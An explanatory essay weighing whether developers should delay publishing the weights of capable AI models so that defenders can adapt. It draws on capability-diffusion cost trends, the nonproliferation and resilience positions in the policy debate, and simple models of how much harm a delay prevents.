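# Adaptation time as an argument for delaying open release of capable AI models

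## What is an open release, and why does its timing matter?

In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. Some people argue that developers of highly capable models should publish the weights later than they could. They argue that a delay gives software defenders, firms and governments time to prepare before everyone can use the capability without restriction, even though it doesn't keep the capability out of the world.

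Waiting to publish a model's weights looks prudent because nobody can take them back afterward. But it can also look pointless, because capabilities spread even when the first developer publishes nothing.

A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text, processes it using billions of stored numbers, and produces more text. These numbers are called weights, or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open models, describes them as defining a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different aspects of its input. Training, the process of finding good values for the weights, is the expensive part, and for the largest models it takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Once training ends, the model is a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run it without further help from the company that made it.

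In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines a closed model as one whose parameters are private and which outsiders can reach only through interfaces the developer controls. It defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of an open-weight model may still keep its training data and code private, as neither is needed to run the model.

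### The steps between closed and open

A model can go through several stages of access before the public can download it. It normally starts in internal use, where only the developer's own staff can run it. The developer may then give access to selected partners, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call Mythos Preview the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish by itself. Anthropic expected other models to gain the same ability eventually, so it gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

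A public interface gives far more people access to a model. Customers use it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that these users can typically query the model but not alter it. Some developers also offer fine-tuning, extra training that adapts a model to a customer's purpose. Even then, the model stays on machines that the developer controls or supervises, and the developer can charge for use and block uses it doesn't allow.

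The last step is to publish the weights, as Meta did in July 2023 with Llama 2, which it released for both research and commercial use. For advanced models, Pilz and colleagues recommend an intermediate option in which the developer shares the weights only with responsible researchers, under agreed procedures. This allows some of the outside scrutiny that full publication does, with far fewer copies in circulation.

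Staged release means making a model available in steps like these, to more people or in larger versions each time. No rule fixes the order or pace, so a company can go from internal use to published weights in one day, or never go beyond the interface. Companies that intend to publish the weights may leave a gap between opening the interface and doing so. In July 2026, AISI was still waiting to test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because the weights were not due until the end of the month. Developers don't always get to choose, since a rival company or a foreign state may steal weights they meant to keep private.

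### What publication makes permanent

Until a developer publishes a model's files, it can still respond if things go wrong. It can watch for misuse, ban the account responsible, repair a safeguard that someone has bypassed, or withdraw the model. These measures work because each request passes through the developer's systems. After publication, someone who downloads the model can run it on a private machine, where nobody monitors its use, and can pass copies to others. Those copies remain even if the developer deletes the files from its own page.

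A downloaded model keeps some protection at first, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. But this refusal behaviour comes from the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. For that reason, AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible. It also says that release permanently removes the wider set of safety measures.

Closed models are vulnerable too, and people regularly talk them into answering requests they should refuse. But when a safeguard on a closed model fails, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it, and those who want to misuse the model are the least likely to switch.

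A developer that withholds a model's weights in March can still publish them in September, but it cannot undo a March release, whatever anyone learns in between. This hardly matters for a harmless model, but it matters a good deal for one whose abilities nobody has fully measured. Pilz and colleagues note that some dangerous abilities may come to light only after a model is broadly available.

Delaying an open release also delays its benefits, which AISI recognises even as it warns about the risks. Organisations can host an open-weight model privately, so that none of their data goes back to the provider. They can adapt it to their own tasks, and they pay only for the computing power it uses. They can also build on it knowing that no provider can change or retire it. Open weights make collaboration and innovation easier, and some safety research requires them, including some of the work of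 AISI's own Model Transparency team. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also lists greater transparency, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by many more people, and a less concentrated market.

The savings can be large. AISI calculated from advertised prices that, on hacking tasks both models solved every time, the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, cost $6.12. A delay postpones these benefits for everyone who would have used the model well, so it needs to bring some benefit in return.

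### Why capabilities spread without the first model's weights

Even if the first developer to reach a worrying capability never publishes, others will still reach it, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown give the best-known account of how this works in AI, adapted from a 2020 paper by Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe on the falling need for training data.

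Their model has two steps. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power, and hardware prices determine how many operations *b* that buys, so *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of the training methods then determines what performance *p* those operations yield, so *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and methods get better, so the same money buys more performance each year.

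The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, which they call the performance effect. The access effect concerns a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. The performance effect also moves the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date.

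To show both effects together, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model that has "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to, then the mid-sized company, and finally the individual. By then, the large developer has much better models. Capabilities therefore diffuse, or spread from their first developer to everyone who wants them, but the leader can stay ahead throughout.

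The historical figures fit this picture fairly well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues also give the two underlying trends. AI chips doubled in performance per dollar about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for that same accuracy every nine months. Together, these trends should cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, which is close to what happened. Pilz and colleagues have less evidence for language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

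The model assumes that everyone benefits equally from better methods, but leading developers now keep theirs secret, which slows the others down. It also assumes constant budgets, but the leaders' budgets have grown enormously (GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million), which lengthens their lead without making X more expensive for the rest. Moreover, not every capability appears first at the leading developers. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did, so a dangerous specialised model in biology might first appear in a fairly small laboratory.

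The assumption that matters most for open release is that people can use only the models they train themselves. It stops holding once a developer publishes a model's weights. The individual in the example no longer has to wait until training a model with X becomes affordable, and needs only enough money to run one. That person can therefore get X as soon as any developer that has reached it publishes the weights, even if that developer was not the first to reach it.

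Running a model has also become much cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

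The cost of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter, compared with 32% a quarter two years later. At the early rate, a task that costs $1,000 would cost a little under $120 after six months. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, much of the drop in cost would happen during the months that a delayed release would cover.

Earlier estimates of the annual price decline, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold on one mathematics test to a thousandfold at some performance levels. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline using an index of 21,024 posted prices. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, and the price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models process far more text to finish a task. Zhu's index is probably the better guide to what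 an ordinary customer pays. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest adequate model, which matters more for the spread of a fixed capability because a person with a small budget will look for that model.

Developers still control a model that people use cheaply through an interface, but they lose that control when people can run a capable model on a machine at home. An August 2025 Epoch AI analysis by Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On the same science exam, for example, OpenAI's closed model o1 scored 75% in December 2024. By July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, a model from the Korean company LG small enough for such a card, scored 74%. Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be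 somewhat longer.

This happened without OpenAI publishing o1. It did require someone to publish a comparable model, and so far someone always has, usually within months of the closed one. Withholding weights lets a developer control its own model but not the spread of the capability, which becomes harder to limit as more companies in more countries become able to train an equivalent. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* concludes that, because development costs are falling, it is infeasible to prevent every actor from building dangerous capabilities.

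Pilz and colleagues accept most of that and still advise developers to be cautious about hastening the spread. They describe a "critical period" between the discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious people get it. This period lasts until somebody else catches up, unless the developer publishes the weights, which ends it at once. If the capability spreads eventually either way, the remaining question is what a later release achieves.

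## How does adapting to a capability differ from avoiding it?

Much of the policy debate about advanced AI is about avoidance, which means stopping developers from building a dangerous capability or keeping it from people who would misuse it. Adaptation means reducing the harm the capability does when many people have it. If a capability will spread anyway, releasing it later can only help through what people do in the meantime.

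Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They judge an adaptive measure by how much harm it would prevent without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. An email filter counts because it catches fraudulent messages even if every criminal has the best model. Training a model to refuse to write such messages does not count, because it changes what the model will do for the criminal.

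Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside avoidance, but they expect avoidance to get harder. They cite an estimate that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. As the number of developers grows, it becomes more likely that some will skip safeguards. The French company Mistral, for example, released some of its weights without safeguards so that users could test and refine their own moderation. Avoidance also tends to block beneficial uses along with harmful ones. A filter that blocks questions about virology may stop a terrorist, but it also stops students and the scientists working on treatments.

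### From a new model to a stolen weapon design

Bernardi and colleagues describe how a new model contributes to damage through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Their running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message written for a specific person.

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model that writes fluent, personal messages (development). The model becomes available to many users, including a cybercriminal (diffusion). The criminal uses it to write to hundreds of employees of an arms manufacturer (use). One of them falls for the message, and the criminal gets into the manufacturer's confidential files (initial harm). The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

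Bernardi and colleagues separate the last two links because a theft does not necessarily lead to deaths, and there may still be time to act after the files are stolen.

Measures at the first two links change the model or who can get it. The developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, make its output easier to recognise as AI-written, or keep the model behind an interface and cut off customers who break the rules. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. They call the three adaptive kinds avoidance, defence and remedy. By "avoidance" they mean society making the harmful use more difficult or less attractive for a criminal who already has the model, rather than keeping the capability out of the world.

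In the example, the manufacturer could make its staff's names and contact details hard to find, which leaves the criminal with fewer people to write to. A state that reliably prosecutes phishing makes the attempt riskier. Military strategists call the first measure deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment. Punishment comes after the crime, but the threat of it deters people beforehand, so Bernardi and colleagues place it at the "use" link.

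Defence is for cases where the criminal sends the messages anyway. The manufacturer can train its staff to spot these messages and can install tools that flag suspicious ones. It can also let only a handful of people open its most sensitive files, and require a colleague's approval each time, so that a single mistake is not enough to expose them.

Remedies apply once the criminal has the files. If the manufacturer has planted false documents among the real ones, the buyer cannot be sure which to trust. Governments can also give staff fewer reasons to work for the foreign state, since a weapon design is often of little use without the unwritten knowledge of the people who built it. For a phishing scam that steals money instead of secrets, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests insurance or a compensation scheme that returns some of the loss.

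These measures work whether the developer published the model's weights, a thief leaked them, or the criminal jailbroke a closed model. Most would also work against a human con artist. But they require many people to act, because every company with valuable files has to train its own staff, while a single developer can decide to withhold a model's weights.

Withholding a model's weights for six months is a form of avoidance, because it affects diffusion. But Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives society more time to adapt. The value of the delay therefore depends on what happens at the later links. If the arms manufacturer does nothing during those six months, it will face the same criminal with the same model when they end.

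### The work that adaptation requires

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of three steps. People first identify, forecast and assess the risks, then look for possible responses and compare them. Finally, they put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work, which starts the cycle again. A society's resilience is its capacity to keep repeating this cycle.

Some of the information needed for the first step can be available early. Reports of large training runs suggest where new abilities may appear, and tests before release show which abilities a finished model has. A limited release lets the developer see how people use the model. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, acted on this kind of foresight when they funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws were widely used.

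The second step involves considering what resources each response requires and whether it would interfere with legitimate activity. Sometimes the right response doesn't exist yet and someone has to invent it.

Bernardi and colleagues seem most worried about the third step. Societies took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood. Acting on AI needs agreement about what to do, institutions with money and technical staff, and often cooperation between countries. AI development may also create problems faster than institutions can respond, and some problems get worse if nobody deals with them quickly. For example, if automation put many people out of work at once, cushioning the first job losses could be easier than repairing the instability that followed.

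### How far the climate comparison goes

Climate policy has a similar distinction. Mitigation, like avoidance, deals with the risk at its source, by reducing carbon dioxide emissions. Adaptation means building flood defences and planting different crops for the warming that happens anyway. Governments do both at once, and Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. They want AI policy to combine the two in a similar way, as they think efforts against the more advanced AI risks have focused heavily on avoidance.

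The comparison with climate change fails in several ways, one of which matters a lot for open release. Cuts in emissions add up, so a country that halves its emissions slows warming a little even if its neighbours do nothing. But if nine developers withhold the weights of a dangerous model and a tenth publishes an equivalent, everyone can have the capability, and the nine have gained only the time it took the tenth to catch up.

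Unlike rising seas, attackers also respond to defences. If a company learns to catch one kind of phishing message, criminals will try another. But AI models can help people defend themselves, which carbon dioxide can't do. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help the software's owner repair them.

Finally, climate planners know much more about the danger they face than people adapting to AI do. Bernardi and colleagues point out that AI often contributes to harm in indirect ways that are hard to predict, while the causes of climate change are simpler and better understood.

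*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* offers road safety as a more hopeful precedent. Deaths rose with the number of vehicles until about 1970, then fell even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving were adaptation in the strict sense, though crumple zones and airbags changed the car itself. But the decline began only after cars had been on the roads for more than half a century.

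### The case for keeping dangerous capabilities contained

Nearly everyone in this debate wants some avoidance and some adaptation, but they disagree about how long to restrict access and how much to give up for it. A useful case for comparing their views is a company that has trained a model able to break into the software that runs power grids and is about to publish the weights.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments treat such models somewhat like the ingredients of nuclear weapons. They are concerned about terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they think threats of retaliation cannot reliably deter. They therefore propose tracking advanced chips to prevent smuggling, protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft, and making companies screen the people who use such models through an interface.

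They begin with a test for any technology that has both civilian and military uses. If it helps defenders more than attackers, everyone should have it. If it helps attackers more and the harm could become catastrophic, governments should limit its spread. If it helps attackers more but the harm stays local, whether to limit it is debatable.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI often favours attackers in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. An engineered pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Infrastructure suffers from "patch lag", where operators leave known flaws unrepaired for years or decades. Some systems cannot stop running for an update, while others depend on a supplier that has gone out of business or on old software that has to stay compatible with other equipment. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the operator missed. Hendrycks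 and colleagues accept that this does not apply to frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser.

On this test, the company with the grid-hacking model should not publish the model's weights. It could still sell filtered and monitored access to customers whose identity it has checked. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open weights have clear benefits and ask for a cost-benefit analysis of each release. For biology, they want a firmer rule, an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

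They set no end date for that rule, but they concede that nonproliferation "is not a permanent defense" and say that it gives policymakers time to build resilience. They propose a lasting restriction, but part of their reason for it is the same as the reason for a temporary one.

Those who advise against sharing a capability widely because attackers have the advantage should change their advice if evidence shows that defenders have gained it. By that standard, they should favour sharing hacking tools widely if grid operators could repair flaws as quickly as browser makers do. A similar change is harder to imagine for engineered pathogens, since many viruses still have no cure.

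Enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points out that nuclear controls work because a bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which few can obtain. AI has no such ingredient. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of them into China, and better algorithms reduce how many a developer needs.

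In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. She thinks the same would happen to controls on a fixed level of AI capability, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling.

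A ban on particular open-weight models would do least to stop the terrorists and criminals it is aimed at, because they are the people most willing to use illegal channels. Some people still think such a ban could work. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* notes that people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face, or run them on the servers of large American cloud companies, and that US law can regulate both. A ban would leave models that failed a safety assessment available only through illegal channels, where ordinary companies would not want them, and this might well weaken a developer's commercial reasons to publish.

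### The case for resilience without restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject nonproliferation in their 2025 Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They regard AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can keep under control without drastic intervention. They borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to deal with harm, and include the sudden release of a capable open-weight model among the shocks a resilient system should be able to absorb.

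Narayanan and Kapoor also use phishing as an example, but to make a different point from Bernardi and colleagues. An attacker scans social media, picks out promising targets, drafts persuasive emails and then uses the stolen passwords. A model that helps with one of these steps lacks the information to distinguish a marketing email from a fraudulent one. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safeguards inside a model will either block legitimate work or fail to stop a determined attacker, so the main protection has to come from email filters, safer browsers and operating systems, and trained staff. Defenders have been improving all of these for decades.

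Some critics of nonproliferation think it makes society more fragile, besides being hard to enforce. They argue that if only a few companies may build capable models, thousands of products will depend on the same ones and share their weaknesses. Similarly, computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Outside researchers would also lose the access they need for safety work. Governments that rely on restriction may neglect other defences, leaving them with little protection when somebody leaks a model's weights.

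Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers might justify keeping some products off the market. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification. A government order against publishing weights would usually have the first two. A company that decides on its own to wait isn't using government power, so much of their argument doesn't apply to it.

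One historical case cited in this debate is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and online banking and shopping came to depend on encryption. The case shows that a government can misjudge a dual-use technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI models that can be used for attacks, since encryption mainly protects its users.

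Their 2025 essay favours open releases as a way to promote competition and put AI in defenders' hands, though it advises policymakers to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. In cybersecurity, they argue, defenders benefit from the same tools as attackers because they can find flaws in their own systems first. Automated tools that find flaws far faster than people can have been freely available for years, and defenders made them part of routine testing. For the company with the grid-hacking model, the essay's general advice therefore leans towards publishing the model while investing heavily in the systems it could attack.

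The Knight Institute essay has more reservations about that advice. It grants that an attacker, unlike a business, can use a new tool without first going through slow organisational change. It says schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. It also accepts that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run", and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Narayanan and Kapoor add that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a restriction delays access by a few months at most. They would rather governments focus on resilience.

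This concession brings Narayanan and Kapoor closer to Hendrycks and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. Both arguments depend on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have old industrial software and pathogens in mind, while Narayanan and Kapoor draw their examples from actively maintained software. They can both be right about their own cases. For a model that threatens power grids, the argument about patching delays seems stronger, because a tool that finds flaws doesn't help an operator who cannot install the repair.

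Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting tools for finding flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changes, so clear evidence of such a change should change their minds. Faster AI progress might also do so. AI Futures Project's critique, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, predicts that within two to ten years AI will start to improve itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will be able to do things that Narayanan and Kapoor consider impossible. Progress that fast would undermine the assumption that institutions will have time to adjust.

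Resilience is also harder to put into practice than restriction, as they acknowledge. It needs laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, and they don't think the US federal government is good at any of this. A restriction needs little more than an order from the president. They respond that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking, which is sensible advice, but that improvement may take longer than developing the next model.

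### Restriction for a limited time

A middle view is that society should restrict a dangerous capability for a while and use the time to adapt. Toner agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier and that current defences are inadequate, but she also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that trying to contain a fixed capability forever would be oppressive and futile. She prefers to make the most of what she calls an adaptation buffer, the time between when people know a capability is coming and when it becomes widely available, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen it.

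Toner writes that when she presses advocates of nonproliferation, they often turn out to favour delaying open releases by a year or two so that defenders can prepare. Because they speak publicly of nonproliferation, opponents think they are calling for permanent surveillance, and the two sides argue bitterly about a policy that few of them want.

Someone who takes this view would ask the company with the grid-hacking model to wait, but would also ask whether the time is being used to adapt. For example, have grid operators been warned, and can they use the model, through a controlled interface, to look for flaws in their own systems? If so, the company has a reason to hold back the weights and a way to judge when to release them. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes a tiered assessment along these lines, of whether a model at a given level of capability is safe to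 release under current conditions. A model that failed the assessment could later pass it unchanged if conditions improved.

People who usually oppose restrictions may find this easier to accept. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates for open models, grants in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight model as capable as Claude Mythos is a more nuanced case than earlier scares, which concerned more hypothetical risks.

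The middle position depends more than the others on timing. Waiting achieves very little if another company has already published an equivalent model. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thought hacking had reached this point by June 2026. He read a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer believed anyone could confine AI's offensive abilities to benign users. Waiting is also hard to justify if nobody uses the time to adapt, because legitimate users then go without the model for no benefit.

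Evidence that adaptation takes much longer than any realistic delay could lead someone to side with Hendrycks and colleagues, because a short delay would not be enough, or with Narayanan and Kapoor, because a long one might be impossible to maintain. Toner admits that her strategy could fail this way, writing that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive within a few years.

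## Why would a temporary delay help if the capability spreads anyway?

A delay can help because the harm a capability does depends partly on how well people have prepared by the time it spreads. Toner's 2025 essay makes this argument in detail, first distinguishing policies about the frontier from policies about a fixed capability.

A policy has a frontier target when it concerns the best models in existence, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to track how fast AI is advancing only has to watch the few companies that can afford the largest training runs. A policy has a fixed-capability target when it concerns a set level of ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox in a garage. Toner illustrates the difference with export controls on chips, which might limit how many companies can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips a frontier model may need, but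 can't stop someone from using eight in a basement.

Terrorists and criminals only need a model that is good enough for the attack, so preventing misuse means denying them a fixed level of capability. Because reaching that level keeps getting cheaper, Toner expects restrictions only to postpone its spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that controls on computing power may affect when a capability spreads rather than whether it does, so society will need to use the extra time.

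### The premises of the argument

An advocate of delaying an open release needs six premises:

1. The capability will become widely available whatever its first developer does.
2. People can tell that it is coming before it is widely available.
3. Defenders can do something in the meantime that will reduce the harm.
4. Withholding the weights makes at least some attackers wait longer.
5. Defenders get more done before the release because of the wait.
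6. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost of waiting.

The falling cost of training makes it hard to dispute the first premise, that capabilities will spread anyway. This premise explains why withholding weights gains only a temporary delay, but the case for withholding them doesn't depend on it. If a capability would never spread otherwise, its developer would have an even better reason to withhold the weights, since that would contain the danger permanently.

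People rely largely on testing to see a capability coming. Toner's adaptation buffer starts when people know what attackers will soon be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. She praises AI companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a bioweapon. By 2025, she thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

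Developers and governments can therefore lengthen the buffer either by delaying wide access to the capability through limited restrictions or by forecasting the capability earlier. Toner supports both. Forecasting doesn't require anyone to go without a model, but a forecast is only useful if it reaches the people who would act on it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts the available time from when companies disclose a dangerous capability to governments, so a company that discovers one in January and tells nobody until June has wasted five months.

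Toner suggests that defenders could teach infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease more widely. Many of these measures don't involve AI. She offers the list as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

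Some people expect defence to be easier than this because defenders will have better models than attackers, and might use GPT-6, for example, to stop attacks planned with GPT-5. Toner thinks this will work in some cases. It is less likely to work where models are approaching a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement makes little practical difference. Pilz and colleagues note that the leading developers then lose their advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the capability itself favours attack or defence. In biology, even a much better model for predicting proteins may not lead to a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

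A better model also has to reach the people who run water plants and power grids. In a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner said that a disaffected teenager could use a new model in an attack long before thousands of infrastructure operators had updated their old code. She therefore expects a dangerous "transition period" even if AI helps defenders more in the long run. Evidence from 2026 fits this. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, a review of the months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, found that new models had made it faster to find software flaws but not to fix them.

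### Who has to wait?

Withholding a model's weights delays some people more than others. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a state agency or a large criminal group may be able to steal the weights, train a copy on a closed model's outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or use a comparable foreign model. A small organisation trying to defend itself often can't do any of these. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the weights delays the defenders more. But an opportunistic attacker with little money or skill may have no substitute, so a delay could keep the capability from them until the release.

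One response is to give selected defenders early access. Commey calls this a defender-first window, and it gives them a head start only if they put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey's model treats both events as random, with a constant chance of happening at any moment. Suppose defenders finish at a rate of *μ* per year and attackers find a substitute at a rate of *λ* per year. The probability that a window of *τ* years succeeds is then

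*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders would beat attackers in a race with no time limit. The second part is the chance that either side finishes before the window ends.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time. Extending it forever would barely help, because defenders would still finish first only one time in nine. In Commey's main scenario, defenders need about five months on average and attackers need a little over a year, so the same one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. The protection a twelve-month delay provides therefore depends heavily on how quickly defenders and attackers work.

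These rates are assumptions, and Commey says nobody has measured the real ones. The model also treats each group's search for a substitute as independent of the others', so it leaves out the important possibility that a rival developer publishes an equivalent model and everyone gets it on the same day.

### How much harm could a delay prevent?

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows why the timing of the defence work matters. Suppose a capability would do 100 units of harm a month if everyone had it and nobody had prepared. The defence work starts on the day people foresee the capability and progresses evenly over 12 months. Finishing half the work prevents half the harm. Attackers can't use the capability until the release.

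If the developer publishes the weights in month 5, defenders still have 7 of their 12 months of work to do. Harm starts at about 58 units a month and falls steadily to zero by month 12, for a total of about 204 units. If the developer waits until month 8, harm starts at about 33 units a month and lasts 4 months, for a total of about 67. The 3-month delay prevents about two-thirds of the harm.

If the work takes *D* months and the release comes *r* months after people foresee the capability, the total harm is 100 × (*D* − *r*)² / (2*D*), as long as the release comes before the work is finished.

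| Defence work | Total harm if released in month 5 | Total harm if released in month 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 12 months, starts when people foresee the capability | 204 | 67 |
| Takes 24 months, starts when people foresee the capability | 752 | 533 |
| Takes 12 months, starts at release | 600 | 600 |

When the work takes 24 months, the delay prevents less than a third of the harm. But it prevents more harm in absolute terms, about 220 units instead of 140, because people are less protected during the three months it covers. So a delay can be worthwhile even if it is much too short for defenders to finish the work.

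If defenders only start at release, total harm is 600 units whatever the release date. A three-month delay only postpones that harm, which is slightly better than suffering it now. In this model, a delay reduces total harm only if defence advances before the release.

A delay may help less for defenders who have no access to the closed model. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may be unable to look for the flaws that a new model can find until the weights are public, so much of the volunteer's work starts at release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that publishing weights can strengthen a society's defences by giving defenders direct access to the model. A developer that wants a delay to help would therefore have to give many of these defenders access in some other way.

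A delay can even make things worse if people relax because of it. If everyone trusts the restriction and starts work in month 6 instead of at the beginning, a release in month 8 causes a loss of about 417 units, twice the loss from a release in month 5 when work starts at the beginning. Critics of restriction have a similar worry. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from improving cyber infrastructure.

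People won't necessarily neglect the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate research priority because efforts to prevent harm had proved insufficient. *Beyond the Binary* urges societies to prepare while threats from open-weight models are still comparatively limited. But much work remains to turn research priorities and advice into actual repairs, such as fixing a power grid.

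The model can also show when to stop waiting. Each extra month of delay prevents the harm people would have suffered in that month, and that harm falls as defences improve. If waiting also loses a steady 25 units of benefits a month, the best release date with a 12-month programme is month 9, when the monthly harm would also be 25. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the decision similarly, as a game in which an AI lab gives defenders a head start of several rounds and weighs their gain against a penalty for each round.

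Commey's fuller comparison includes the benefits of openness, misuse by opportunists and the fact that a developer can't recall published weights. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards was the best policy in 44% of cases, a defender-first window in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These figures aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose for those assumptions. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32% of cases.

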